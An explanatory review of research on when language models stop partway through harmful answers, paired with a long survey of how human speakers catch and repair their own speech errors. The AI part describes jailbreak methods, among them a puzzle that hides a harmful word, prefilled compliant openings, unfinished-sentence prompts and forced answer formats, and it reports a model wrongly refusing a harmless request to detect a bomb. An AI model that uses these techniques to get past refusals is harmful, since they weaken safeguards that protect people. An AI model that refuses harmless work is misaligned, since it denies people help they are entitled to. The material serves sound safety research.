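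Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, use a Markov chain to calculate the chance that a response ever becomes harmful. If each token makes the response harmful with probability 0.02, makes it a refusal with probability 0.08 and otherwise does neither, that chance is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.08), or 20%. The calculation assumes that a model never leaves a refusal, which the insertion experiment contradicts. The researchers also prove that enough training can make a refusal almost impossible to leave. But they represent training as a direct increase in the probability of staying in a refusal, so the theorem cannot explain why real training doesn't achieve this.

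### The chance of turning back

A simple illustrative calculation shows what these theories imply for the length of a harmful continuation. Suppose the model has a fixed chance h of turning back at each token. The continuation then survives n tokens with probability

(1 − h)ⁿ

With h = 5% and n = 20, this is about 36%, so even a small chance of stopping at each token ends most harmful continuations fairly soon, provided the chance doesn't shrink. With h = 0.1% and the same n, it is 98%.

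The chance h of turning back at each token may well shrink as the harmful text grows. If h starts at 5% and falls by a tenth of its value with each token, about 60% of continuations never turn back. In the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, however, Llama2-Chat and Vicuna recovered more often once the harmful opening passed a certain length.

To raise h, Young adds a training penalty for failing to turn back after harmful text that someone else supplies, so the model no longer has to produce the bad starts itself. In this analysis, the best response to a penalty of strength b beyond the harm horizon is to add b to the log odds of turning back, ln(h / (1 − h)). A penalty of 4 would raise h from 0.1% to about 5.2%, and the share of continuations that survive 20 tokens would fall from 98% to about 35%. A lower original h requires a stronger penalty, which may pull the model further from fluent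 text.

The chance of turning back may also depend on grammar. "However, I cannot help with this" fits more naturally after a full stop than in the middle of a phrase. The table compares three made-up cases in which every sentence has 20 tokens. It shows the share of harmful continuations still going after each number of tokens. The end-of-sentence chance of turning back applies at the 20th token of each sentence.

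| Tokens written | 5% chance at every token | No chance inside a sentence, 64% at its end | 0.1% chance inside a sentence, 30% at its end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 100% | 99% |
| 19 | 38% | 100% | 98% |
| 20 | 36% | 36% | 69% |
| 60 | 5% | 5% | 32% |

The first two cases look the same at the end of every sentence, but they differ in how much harm reaches the reader. Of a possible 20 harmful tokens in the opening sentence, the model writes about 12 on average in the first case and always writes all 20 in the second. An experiment that stopped at 19 tokens would wrongly suggest that the second model never recovers, and one that looked only at complete sentences would miss the difference between the two. Longer sentences make the second case worse, because a model that can turn back only at a full stop will finish a sentence of 60 harmful tokens first.

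## Evidence from inside models that harm is recognised while the sentence goes on

A model that stops a harmful answer only at the end of a sentence may not have detected the harm any earlier, or it may have detected the harm at once but continued the sentence anyway. The text looks the same in both cases, so researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes each token. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used activations to trace a response in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, began to answer a harmful request and then stopped by itself.

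### How attribution graphs work

In a transformer, attention layers move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and other layers process the information at each position with units called neurons. A neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a substitute made of 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can name, such as a certain word, the start of a sentence or a harmful request.

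An attribution graph is a diagram of how the active features led to one particular output token, with links showing which features raised or lowered the activity of others. The researchers remove the minor links and group features with similar meanings. For example, when the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". The researchers checked this in the original model by replacing the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

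These checks are needed because the graph describes the substitute, which reproduces the model imperfectly. The graph also copies the original model's attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) without explaining them. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they published cases that worked. Their findings show that a mechanism can occur in a model, but not how often it does.

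### A response that stopped at the end of a sentence

When the researchers asked the model directly how to make a bomb, it refused from the first word. Features for bombs and the word "make" together activated features for making a bomb, which in turn activated features for harmful requests and refusals.

The researchers then tried a jailbreak, a request written to get past safety training, that hid the word "bomb" in a puzzle. The model wrote the solution and a sentence with some harmful information, then began a new sentence with "However" and declined to give details. The model produced this bad start itself, since nobody had supplied an opening for its response.

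The model wrote the word before it had identified the subject. Separate groups of features each contributed part of the word, and no feature combined the parts beforehand, so nothing could yet trigger a refusal.

Once the word was in the text, the model could read it, but it still did not refuse. Two features related to harmful requests or refusals became active, but only at about 30% and 10% of the levels they reached after the direct request. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the model had not yet connected the bomb with the request to make something. Features for making a bomb became active only when the model restated the request at the start of its answer.

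To test this, the researchers activated one of those features earlier, on the solution to the puzzle. Features for harmful requests then became active too, and the model could refuse immediately. Activating features for bombs in general had much less effect, raising the chance of a refusal from almost zero to at most 6%. This supports the explanation, but the researchers had to set the feature to ten times its later level, so the experiment doesn't show that a normal level would have been enough.

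After the model restated the request, the features for making a bomb reached about 80% of their level in the direct request, and the model had about a 5% chance of starting a refusal. One word later, after the verb that introduced the instructions, it avoided the specifics in about 30% of completions by finishing with a vague phrase and saying that it would not explain further. Once it had written the first specific detail, it had almost no chance of stopping until the clause or sentence ended. The researchers checked the plausible alternatives at each position and found that nearly all of them continued the same list.

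This resembles the hypothetical case of a model that rarely switches to a refusal mid-sentence but often does at the end, except that here the chance of switching mid-sentence varied. The 30% figure suggests that the model doesn't need to reach a full stop before refusing. After the verb, the sentence could still take an object that revealed nothing, followed by a refusal, whereas a refusal halfway through a list of specifics would have broken the grammar.

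These percentages apply to a single prompt. When the researchers changed one word of the puzzle, the model was very likely to refuse as soon as it had restated the request.

### What starting a new sentence changes

In the graph for "However", features for harmful requests combined with features for a new sentence, which are active on full stops. Lindsey and colleagues set the "new sentence" features to zero in two experiments. When they froze the attention patterns, the model mostly stopped writing "However" but still refused, starting with "I" instead. When they let the attention patterns respond to the change, the model continued to comply with the harmful request.

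The "new sentence" features affected only how the refusal began when attention was frozen, but affected whether the model refused at all when attention could change. A new sentence may change which earlier tokens the model draws on, perhaps giving more weight to the harmful request, but the experiments do not test this directly. The researchers acknowledge that the key mechanism is missing from their graphs and seems to depend on how the attention patterns form.

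They also tried discouraging the model from using punctuation. This made the jailbreak somewhat more effective, and in their example the model never switched to refusing. The result fits their explanation, but an instruction about punctuation could change a response in other ways.

### An opening that prolonged a refusal

Text already written can also make a model too cautious. In a short follow-up in *Circuits Updates*, Chen and Lindsey (2025) spelled out the word "bomb" letter by letter and again asked how to make one. The model refused, but the word "make" had little weight in the graph. This suggested that the verb hardly mattered, so they asked how to detect a bomb instead. The model refused this harmless request too, and its first sentence wrongly described it as a request to create a bomb.

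The graph for the word "creating" suggests that because the model had opened with words that signal a refusal, the sentence had to name something being refused. Features for refusing combined with features for bombs to produce a verb that would fit. When the researchers suppressed the refusal features, the model completed the sentence by accurately describing the request, which it does not normally refuse. When they suppressed the features for writing "bomb", it named an unrelated activity that it does refuse.

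Chen and Lindsey conclude that grammatical coherence "cuts both ways", which fits the effect of the supplied apologies in Qi and colleagues' experiment. The follow-up is better evidence about how a refusal continues than about how it starts. When the researchers tried to trace why the model had begun to refuse, they mostly reached "error nodes" in the graph, which represent whatever the substitute fails to reproduce. They ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

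### Unfinished sentences in small open models

Kim, Park and Choi (2025), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Language Models*, tested the effect of sentence endings on a larger scale, with 210 harmful questions in seven categories. They gave the models each question either as a complete sentence or as an unfinished one, with the question mark replaced by a comma and a few words that began an answer. Some of these endings introduced a method and others an example. Another model, Gemma-3-12B, judged the responses and noted when a refusal followed harmful content. The table gives the percentages for complete questions and for endings that introduced a method.

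| Model | Complete: harm only | Complete: harm, then refusal | Unfinished: harm only | Unfinished: harm, then refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 7 | 5 | 46 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1 | 0 | 4 | 26 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 2 | 12 | 30 |
| EXAONE-3.5-2.4B | 8 | 5 | 32 | 21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6 | 3 | 41 | 26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base model) | 0 | 0 | 70 | 3 |

Every model produced far more harmful content after an unfinished sentence. For Qwen3-4B, the total rose from 3% to 42%. Endings that introduced an example had a smaller effect in all six models. The base model usually ended its output immediately after a complete question, so its zeros do not mean that it was safe.

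The models differed more in how often they went on to refuse. Gemma-3-4B did so in nearly nine out of ten of its harmful responses to these unfinished sentences, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in about four out of ten, and the base model in only one in 24. The end of a sentence may give a model a chance to refuse, but whether it does seems to depend on its training.

*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (Kim, Park and Choi, 2026) is an extended study of nine kinds of prompt endings and models with up to 32 billion parameters. It reports that harmful content mostly came before the end of the sentence and refusals mostly after it. But endings that introduced a correction or a hypothetical case led to fewer harmful responses than complete questions did. An unfinished sentence therefore causes the effect only if its wording also leads towards a harmful answer.

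The ordinary chat format, which marks each speaker's turn with special tokens, removed most of the effect of unfinished sentences in one model and strengthened it in another. In plain text without those tokens, unfinished sentences raised the rate of harmful responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 32.9% to 57.9%. With the tokens, the rate went from 16.7% to 18.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For Qwen3-4B, the rate rose more with the tokens (42.4% to 65.5%) than without them (24.3% to 32.6%).

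The model judge probably overcounted harm, but human judges also found harm more often in responses to unfinished questions. In one set of Llama responses, human judges rated 24.8% of answers to complete questions and 47.1% of answers to unfinished ones as harmful, compared with 32.9% and 63.3% for the model judge. The size of the models is a more serious limitation. Kim and colleagues also found partly harmful continuations from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, with generally low scores, but did not compare complete and unfinished questions in those models.

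### Neurons linked to the end of a sentence

In both studies, the researchers looked for neurons whose activity correlated with the position just before a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. When they doubled the activity of these neurons, the models refused more often. When they cut it to a quarter, the models refused less often and gave more harmful answers. Quadrupling the original activity mostly produced unrelated text.

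Kim and colleagues also identified neurons that were linked to sentence endings when the model was told to keep writing, but not when it was told to stop if it detected harm. Amplifying these neurons led to more harmful answers, but it also led the model to answer more harmless questions that it would otherwise have refused. The neurons may therefore suppress refusals in general, in which case the experiment provides little evidence about sentence endings in particular. They report that none of their interventions produced a truly abrupt refusal.

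*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) identifies 26 features that help models correct themselves after an intervention on their activations has pushed them off topic. Removing all 26 together made these corrections less common. About half of the features were no more active on off-topic text than on relevant text, so they cannot all be simple mistake detectors. It is not known whether the same features help a model correct itself after it starts to write something harmful.

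Training can change how early a model refuses. Kim and colleagues trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse 1,000 harmful requests, one using complete sentences and the other using unfinished ones. Both versions almost never gave a harmful answer without a later refusal. But after endings that introduced a method, the version trained on complete sentences gave harmful content and then refused 42.4% of the time, while the version trained on unfinished ones never did so. Models can therefore learn to refuse mid-sentence, much as human speakers can break off partway through one.

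This ability did not transfer well. In the extended study, similar training helped mainly with one of the endings it covered, and the model became more vulnerable to several endings the training left out.

### Late, weak or ineffective recognition

The experiments so far are compatible with three explanations of why a model continues a harmful response. Recognition may be late, with no internal signal of harm until the model has written some of the harmful text. It may be weak, with a fainter signal than for a request the model refuses. Or it may be ineffective, because the signal is strong but something else determines the next word. All three seem to have occurred in turn in Claude's response to the puzzle, with no signal before the first word, a weak one just after it, and a strong but ineffective one once the model had restated the request.

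Prefills provide a clean test because a token in a transformer can draw only on the tokens before it, so a prefill cannot change the activations in the prompt. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) reports results from probes (simple classifiers that read a property from activations) trained to detect harmful requests at the last token of the prompt in four small models. When an agreeable opening was prefilled, the models answered nearly all the harmful requests. The probes' average scores for the requests the models answered ranged from 0.91 to 0.98 out of 1, about the same as for requests the models refused without a prefill. This is strong evidence against late recognition of harm as the reason prefills work. Prefills would also not affect a monitor that reads the prompt.

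When Kwon used a milder opening, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29. Across all pairs of one refused and one answered request, the refused one had the higher harm score 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 50% by chance. The sample is small, but it suggests that a stronger harm signal can still make a model more likely to refuse after a mild opening.

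Kwon then tested whether the model continued because it was attending back to the prefill. In a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters, they blocked the early part of the response from attending to the prefill. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of responses with harmful content fell from 51% to 18%. Blocking an equal amount of attention to other tokens had almost no effect.

The same experiment on the base model lowered the share of outputs with harmful content from 64% to 25%. A base model has no safety training, so the prefill cannot work there by disabling a safety mechanism. It appears to work mostly through the model's ordinary tendency to continue a text. When that tendency weakened, the chat model sometimes refused, so its safety training did have an effect. A base model with 7 billion parameters gave similar results, but the chat model of that size did not clearly return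 to refusing.

The signal's timing also mattered. Adding a harm signal to the activations over the first half of a short response, including the prefill, brought refusals to 42%. Adding it over the second half brought them to only 6%, even at double strength. This fits the low chance of Claude turning back mid-sentence. But each response had only 18 generated tokens, and Kwon did not test whether the signal would work again at the start of a new sentence.

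Jailbreaks that change the prompt itself succeed for different reasons, depending on the method. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured separate signals for harm and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. With role-play requests, the harm signal stayed strong but the refusal signal was weak. Rewording the request weakened the harm signal, and disguising it as computer code weakened both. While the models wrote their harmful answers, both signals were strong for the role-play and reworded requests, and moderate for those disguised as code.

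Chua and colleagues conclude that models recognise harm as they write it, but that the refusal signal comes too late to change the response. However, they defined the harm signal during writing as the average difference between activations for harmful and harmless answers, so it could reflect the subject of the text without marking it as something to refuse. Training that strengthened the harm and refusal signals together cut the average attack success rate by a factor of more than four, which suggests that connecting the two helps. But this training also included written refusals, which may explain some of the improvement.

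Evidence from model weights suggests that recognising harm is separate from producing it. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, removed about one weight in every 100,000 to 200,000, selecting those that contributed most to harmful answers and little to ordinary tasks. The models then gave far fewer harmful answers under several jailbreaks, and went back to refusing even after a harmful prefill. They could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks. They also refused more harmless requests, but greater caution cannot explain the whole effect, because harmful answers became rarer even when the researchers had disabled refusals.

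A model can recognise harm and still fail to refuse even when no one has supplied the opening of its answer. *SafeDepth* (2026) reports that 62 of 200 harmful prompts registered as dangerous at a middle stage of the network's computation but still received a harmful answer. This is direct evidence that recognising harm does not always prevent a harmful answer, although a probe shows only that information is present in the network, not that the model uses it.

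### The first word and the required form of an answer

Models that reason before answering may lose the refusal signal as soon as they begin to write. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared small reasoning models from DeepSeek with ordinary chat models from the same families. The two groups' refusal signals were partly similar while the models read a harmful prompt, but the reasoning models' signal dropped sharply at the first generated token. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes a later drop, in the last tokens before the final answer, and traces it to particular attention heads, which are separate units within an attention layer.

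A drop at the first token is hard to interpret by itself, because the measurement also reflects the word at that position. Kwon found that a harmless, unrelated opening lowered a similar reading even more than an agreeable one did. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, most responses began with a word such as "Okay", including some that ended in a refusal. Their intervention is stronger evidence, because it shows that the first word affects the outcome, whatever the signal at that position means. Making the model start with a single safety-related word lowered the attack success rate from 37.4% to 4.5% in one reasoning model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in another.

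A model can become committed to answering even when it has no sentence to finish. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on questions about hazardous knowledge, asked either in open form or as multiple-choice questions that required a single letter. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even of questions they usually refused in open form.

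The probability of a refusal token rose gradually from layer to layer with open questions, but stayed near zero with multiple-choice questions, where the probability of an answer letter rose sharply in the middle layers. When the researchers disabled ten attention heads in Llama that promoted the letters, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.64 and that of a refusal token rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. The effect was small, and weaker still in Qwen, but it suggests that a required answer format can compete with a refusal before the model has written anything.

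## How speakers plan, catch and repair their own speech

People also start sentences before they know how they will finish them, because they talk too fast to do otherwise. Dutch speakers average 4.23 syllables a second in conversation, according to *Syntactic flexibility and planning scope*, but need about 600 milliseconds to prepare a single word and begin saying it. If they prepared each word only after finishing the one before, they would pause for more than half a second between words. Fluent speakers must therefore prepare later words while saying earlier ones.

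### Starting before the sentence is ready

*Lexical Planning in Sentence Production Is Highly Incremental* explains that most theories of speaking distinguish three stages: deciding what to say, finding the words, grammar and sounds to express it, and moving the mouth to say it. In 1987, Kempen and Hoenkamp described how these stages can run at the same time, each on a different part of the sentence. Psychologists call this incremental processing. Someone who says "My sister sold her car in March" may be looking for the word "car" while saying "my sister", and may not yet have decided to mention the month.

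A speaker who starts early with "my sister" has to fit the rest of the sentence to that opening. If it then seems better to begin with the car, the speaker must either keep the opening or start again.

*A Cross-Linguistic Study of Individual Differences in Speech Planning* lists proposals for how far ahead people plan their speech, ranging from a single speech sound to a whole phrase, and suggests that there may be no fixed unit. How far ahead they plan depends partly on circumstances. Ferreira and Swets found in 2002 that speakers plan less of their message in advance under time pressure, and *Scope of Message Planning* reports the same effect when speakers have more to keep in mind.

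People also seem to differ in how much they plan before speaking. In *Linguistic experience and processing speed differentially affect lexical retrieval and structural assembly*, people with better working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) took longer to start speaking but less time to say the sentence, which suggests that they planned more of it in advance. The slower start appeared only after the researchers had allowed for processing speed and experience with language, so a slow start alone isn't enough to tell that someone is planning more.

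### What speakers repair

Speakers often revise what they have begun to say. Nakatani and Hirschberg (1994) cite studies of large speech collections in which about 10% of spontaneous utterances contained a self-correction. But many mistakes go uncorrected. *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* (Gauvin and Hartsuiker, 2020) reports that speakers corrected 70% to 80% of sound errors and 50% to 63% of wrong words in a collection of slips that the linguist Rudolf Meringer published in 1908. Meringer wrote the slips down from memory, so these figures may not be accurate.

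In *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, Levelt (1983) tape-recorded 53 Dutch-speaking adults describing patterns of coloured dots so that a listener could draw them. Their 2,809 descriptions contained 959 repairs. Because Levelt knew what each pattern looked like, he could also find the colour mistakes that speakers had missed.

One speaker said, in translation, "Go from left again to, uh, from pink again to blue." The word "left" was wrong, and the speaker said three more syllables before stopping. The speaker then said "uh" and restarted the phrase at "from".

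Only 42% of the repairs corrected an error, nearly always a wrong word. In another 30%, the original words were correct but ambiguous, imprecise or inconsistent with the speaker's earlier wording. For example, one speaker replaced "a blue spot" with the more precise "a blue disc". A further 25% consisted only of a hesitation or a repeated word, so Levelt could not tell what problem, if any, the speaker had noticed. In 1%, the speaker gave up the message and began a different one. The remaining repairs were too confused to classify.

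Speakers also made their repairs easy to follow. They used different expressions when correcting an error than when improving on a correct word, and they favoured "uh" when they had caught the trouble quickly. The new words usually fitted the grammar of the abandoned ones, much as two phrases joined by "or" fit each other. For instance, "Did you give, uh, lend her the book?" works because "give or lend her the book" is grammatical. Levelt found that the introductory expression and the first word of the correction were almost always enough for listeners to connect the correction to what came before.

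The colour mistakes provide some evidence that speakers plan ahead. In 28 of the 187 mistakes Levelt could use to test this, the speaker said the colour that was due next, compared with about 19 expected by chance. In 17 of the 28, that colour belonged to the following sentence. The excess over chance is small, but it suggests that speakers sometimes have a word ready well before they need to say it.

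### Whether speakers stop at once

Levelt proposed that people stop speaking as soon as they detect a problem, wherever they are in the sentence. He called this the main interruption rule and allowed a delay of up to about 200 ms between detecting the problem and stopping. The rule is hard to test because recordings show when a speaker stopped but not when the speaker noticed the problem.

Speakers' tendency to stop at the ends of phrases seemed at first to contradict the rule. When they continued for at least a syllable after the trouble, they stopped at the end of a phrase in 66% of cases, whereas a phrase ended at 58% of comparable points in their other sentences. They might have noticed the problem earlier and finished the phrase before stopping, or been more likely to notice it near the end of the phrase.

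Levelt compared these delayed stops with stops that came immediately after the trouble, and found that 74% of the immediate stops fell at the ends of phrases. If speakers had been finishing phrases on purpose, that share should have been lower than the share for delayed stops. The result suggests instead that speakers were better at noticing problems at the ends of phrases.

The colour mistakes supported this conclusion. Speakers corrected 218 of them and missed 254. They corrected 57% of the wrong colour words at the end of a phrase, but only about 15% of those furthest from the end. The figures for earlier positions are less precise because 329 of the 472 mistakes came at the end. Levelt's explanation is that planning the message takes more attention early in a phrase, leaving more for checking later.

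Speakers were also more likely to break off a word when it was wrong. They did so in 23% of error repairs, but in only 7% of repairs to words that were merely imprecise or ambiguous. After passing an error, they seldom stopped in the middle of a later word that was correct. Levelt suggests that breaking off a word signals to the listener that it is wrong, so speakers avoid doing this to correct words.

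Speakers could stop in awkward places, since 67 of the 172 words they broke off ended in a fragment that could not be a Dutch word. The tendency to finish correct words is therefore an exception to the main interruption rule, as Levelt accepted. But speakers also finished 77% of the wrong words they later corrected. To preserve the rule, Levelt assumed that in most of these cases the speaker hadn't noticed the mistake until they had finished the word.

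Later studies cast doubt on the assumption that speakers stop before they plan a correction. Blackmer and Mitton (1991), in *Theories of monitoring and the timing of repairs in spontaneous speech*, timed 1,525 repairs by 61 callers to a radio talk show. Many callers began the correction sooner after stopping than any existing theory predicted. If they planned corrections only after stopping, there would have to be a pause before each correction began. Blackmer and Mitton conclude that people can plan corrections while they are still talking, and that this conflicts with the main interruption rule.

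When the gap is very short, the speaker must have started planning the correction before speech stopped. This doesn't prove that speakers delay stopping, because stopping takes time and a speaker could plan a simple correction in the meantime.

Seyfeddinipur, Kita and Indefrey (2008), in *How speakers interrupt themselves in managing problems in speaking*, tested more directly whether speakers stop when they detect a problem or when they are ready to repair it. They divided 448 repairs into minor ones, such as correcting a speech sound, and major ones, such as starting the sentence again, and measured the gap before each repair. A new sentence should take longer to plan than a corrected sound, so speakers who stopped as soon as they detected a problem should leave longer gaps before major repairs. The researchers conclude that speakers stopped when they were ready to produce the repair. Stopping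 earlier would have been more accurate, because the listener would have heard fewer wrong words, but waiting kept the speech fluent.

Other experiments suggest that speakers can either stop quickly or wait. Gauvin and Hartsuiker describe a study by Brédart in which people completed short words more often than long ones before stopping. This would be expected if people stop after a fairly constant delay, since a short word is more likely to be over by then. Tydgat and colleagues found that speakers can stop very quickly but sometimes wait, for instance because they have no correction ready.

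### How long stopping and correcting take

Researchers divide the time around a stop into the error-to-cutoff interval, from the start of the wrong word to the moment the speaker stops, and the cutoff-to-repair interval, from that moment to the start of the correction. If someone begins to say "yellow", stops after 150 ms and starts to say "orange" 100 ms later, the error-to-cutoff interval is 150 ms and the cutoff-to-repair interval is 100 ms.

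Both intervals can be shorter than 200 ms. According to Gauvin and Hartsuiker, a speaker would need about 350 to 400 ms to hear the mistake, recognise it and then stop. In the fastest stops, the speaker must therefore have noticed something wrong before hearing the word.

The error-to-cutoff intervals also form two groups. Nooteboom and Quené provoked slips such as "bood geer" for "good beer" and found one peak at around 140 ms and another roughly 500 ms later. They think speakers caught the early group in inner speech, the planned sounds of a word before the mouth produces them, and the late group after they had started to say the word. The two groups overlap widely. Nooteboom and Quené's later paper, *Temporal aspects of self-monitoring for speech errors*, estimates that the early group ranges from close to zero to more than a second. A single interval is therefore weak evidence of how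 the speaker caught that error.

Hartsuiker and Kolk (2001), in *Error monitoring in speech production*, used a computer simulation to test whether a check on inner speech could be fast enough. They based the simulation on Levelt's theory that people check both their planned and spoken words with the system they use to understand others. The table shows the basic times they assumed for checking one word and stopping.

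| Step | Checking a spoken word | Checking a planned word |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing it | 50 ms | none |
| Understanding it | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| Comparing it with the intended word | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| Stopping | 150 ms | 150 ms |
| Total | 350 ms | 300 ms |

The total times are similar, but the check on a planned word starts earlier, before the speaker begins to say it. On average, this check stops the simulated speaker about 200 ms after the wrong word begins. The times vary at random, so some stops come much sooner.

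With both checks in place, the simulation reproduced the observed spread of the two intervals and the way both get shorter when people speak faster. Without the check on planned words, the error-to-cutoff intervals were much too long. This is good evidence that speakers check their words before hearing them, but weaker evidence that they use their comprehension system to do so, because any check that took about as long would fit the data equally well. Nooteboom and Quené also point out that the 500 ms between the two peaks is considerably longer than the simulation would predict.

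Hartsuiker and Kolk assumed that speakers start planning the correction at the same time as they start to stop speaking. This could explain why corrections can follow the interruption without a gap, even when the speaker hasn't deliberately waited.

Nooteboom and Quené then tested such predictions by having people repeat four-word tongue twisters at speed. The interval between stopping and starting the correction was exactly 0 ms more often than expected from a smooth distribution. A correction may be ready before the speaker has stopped, but it cannot begin until then, so these cases are all recorded as zero.

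Speakers also caught fewer errors in the middle of a word than at its beginning, and took longer to start correcting them after stopping. Nooteboom and Quené suggest that people pay less attention to the later sounds of a word because the earlier ones make them easier to predict. Levelt had found the reverse across a phrase, with speakers detecting errors better towards the end.

### Listening to oneself

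Levelt's perceptual loop theory holds that speakers catch their own errors by listening to both their inner and spoken words, working out what they mean and comparing the result with what they intended to say. Levelt had two main reasons for preferring this account. People can already detect errors in other people's speech, so the theory needs no extra mechanism for detecting their own. He also argued that speakers probably have no access to the intermediate steps of speech production, only to their intentions and the finished product.

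Some direct evidence supports the theory. People notice more errors in other people's speech than in their own, but they notice meaning errors and sound errors in about the same proportions in both. They can also catch slips in sentences they repeat silently.

In *Self-Monitoring in Speaking*, Roelofs (2020) defends the theory with an experiment in which people saw a picture and pressed a button if its name contained a certain sound. Their speed depended on how far into the word its sounds set it apart from every other word in the language. That point also affects how quickly people recognise a word they hear, but it did not affect how quickly people in the experiment named the pictures aloud. Roelofs takes this as a sign that people inspect inner speech with their comprehension system. Gauvin and Hartsuiker think the effect could instead reflect how predictable each sound is from those before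 it.

Roelofs argues that speakers can listen to both their inner and spoken words without hearing an echo, because inner speech specifies a word's sounds only abstractly, without acoustic detail. He is answering a common objection that they would hear one, since the two would arrive about half a second apart. He also cites an experiment in which people checked the sounds of a silently translated word while counting aloud. The counting did not change the pattern of results, so people can apparently monitor inner speech while saying something else.

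Experiments with loud noise are harder to reconcile with the original theory. If speakers caught late errors by hearing them, they should have caught fewer when noise drowned out their voices, but Nooteboom and Quené found no such effect. Speakers may instead have felt the mistakes in their lips and tongue.

An earlier experiment by Lackner and Tuller supports this possibility. With noise, speakers still caught 84% of errors in where the mouth forms a consonant, compared with 92% without it. They caught only 19% of errors in voicing, the difference between sounds such as "b" and "p", compared with 72% without noise. Speakers can presumably feel the position of the tongue more easily than voicing.

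### Evidence from people with brain damage

If people monitor themselves by understanding their own speech, damage to comprehension should also damage self-monitoring. Marshall, Rappaport and Garcia-Bunuel described a woman who had almost completely lost the ability to understand speech and other sounds, although her hearing was physically intact. She still corrected, or tried to correct, many of her sound errors but ignored her errors of meaning. Other patients understood speech and could detect other people's errors but often missed their own.

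A patient known as G. shows why such cases need careful interpretation. G. had Broca's aphasia, a language disorder that makes speech slow and effortful. When listening to other people, G. detected 84% of sound errors, about the same as healthy people (86%), but only 60% of meaning errors, compared with their 89%. When speaking, G. successfully repaired 64% of meaning errors but only 38% of sound errors. G. often made several attempts to repair a sound error, so many of the failures probably came from difficulty producing the right sounds. The low repair rate could therefore be mistaken for a failure to notice sound errors when speaking, even though G. noticed them when listening.

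Gauvin and Hartsuiker think the patient evidence as a whole cannot be reconciled with the perceptual loop theory. Roelofs disagrees, and in his version of the theory the speech-production system sends planned words directly to the comprehension system. The speaker then compares the word chosen for production with the word recognised. Damage to this comparison could impair self-monitoring while leaving the understanding of other people intact. Damage to the path from the ear could impair the understanding of other people but leave self-monitoring intact, because inner speech does not travel along that path.

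These additions make the theory compatible with more of the evidence but less simple, and simplicity was one of its main attractions. Nozari (2020), in *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?*, argues that the revised theory belongs to a different class, because the monitor now compares two sets of representations and no longer treats one's own speech like someone else's. In *On (Correctly Representing) Comprehension-Based Monitoring in Speaking*, Roelofs replies that any theory in which the comprehension system does the monitoring counts as comprehension-based. Part of the dispute is therefore about definitions, but there is also a substantive disagreement over whether speakers need the comprehension system to catch an error before they say it.

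### Conflict between competing words

Nozari, Dell and Schwartz proposed in 2011 that people can detect many errors without listening to themselves. When someone chooses a word, related words also become active and compete with it. The chosen word is usually much more active than its competitors when it is correct, and only slightly more active when it is an error. Suppose a speaker means to say "cat". If "cat" has an activity of 0.9 and "dog" 0.2, there is little conflict. If "dog" has 0.6 and "cat" 0.55, the speaker will say "dog", but the conflict is high. That conflict can serve as a warning even though nothing in the system has identified "cat" as the right word.

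The researchers tested the idea in a simulated network with one layer for words and another for speech sounds. A suitable threshold for conflict caught about half of the network's errors and raised a false alarm on fewer than 1% of correct words. They also weakened the network's connections to match the speaking difficulties of people with aphasia. How well these patients detected their own errors depended closely on how well they could produce words and little on their comprehension. The theory predicts this because damage to production makes conflict common on correct words too, so it no longer distinguishes errors reliably.

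Another study of people with aphasia, by Schuchard, Middleton and Schwartz, also suggests that people can detect an error without knowing the correct word. Patients sometimes rejected what they had said without offering a replacement. This was much more common with errors of meaning (38%) than with errors of sound (8%), and rejections came faster than repairs. If patients detected errors only by comparing each word with the correct one, they would presumably have had a replacement available more often.

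Supporters of the theory also point to brain recordings. Between 50 and 150 ms after a person starts to make a wrong response, electrodes on the scalp pick up a brief negative voltage that researchers trace to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain. The signal occurs in both speech and non-language tasks, as expected if a general mechanism responds to conflict. Roelofs argues that the region instead helps direct and adjust mental effort, and the voltage alone doesn't show which account is right.

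The theory doesn't explain how speakers stop or correct themselves, or how people detect errors in someone else's speech. It would also have difficulty explaining many of the repairs in Levelt's recordings. For example, a speaker who replaces "spot" with "disc" may have felt no competition between the words, and may have just realised that "spot" was too vague for the listener.

### Predicting how a word will sound and feel

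A third approach comes from research on how people control their movements. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it may also predict how the result will sound and feel. Researchers call this a forward model. If the actual sensation differs from the prediction, the speaker can adjust the movement.

Guenther's DIVA model, a detailed computer model of speech movements, works in this way. It can explain why people quickly adjust their speech when an experimenter alters the sound of their voice in their headphones, and how children learn to produce the sounds they hear. But as Nozari notes, it cannot explain how someone detects an error before their mouth starts to move.

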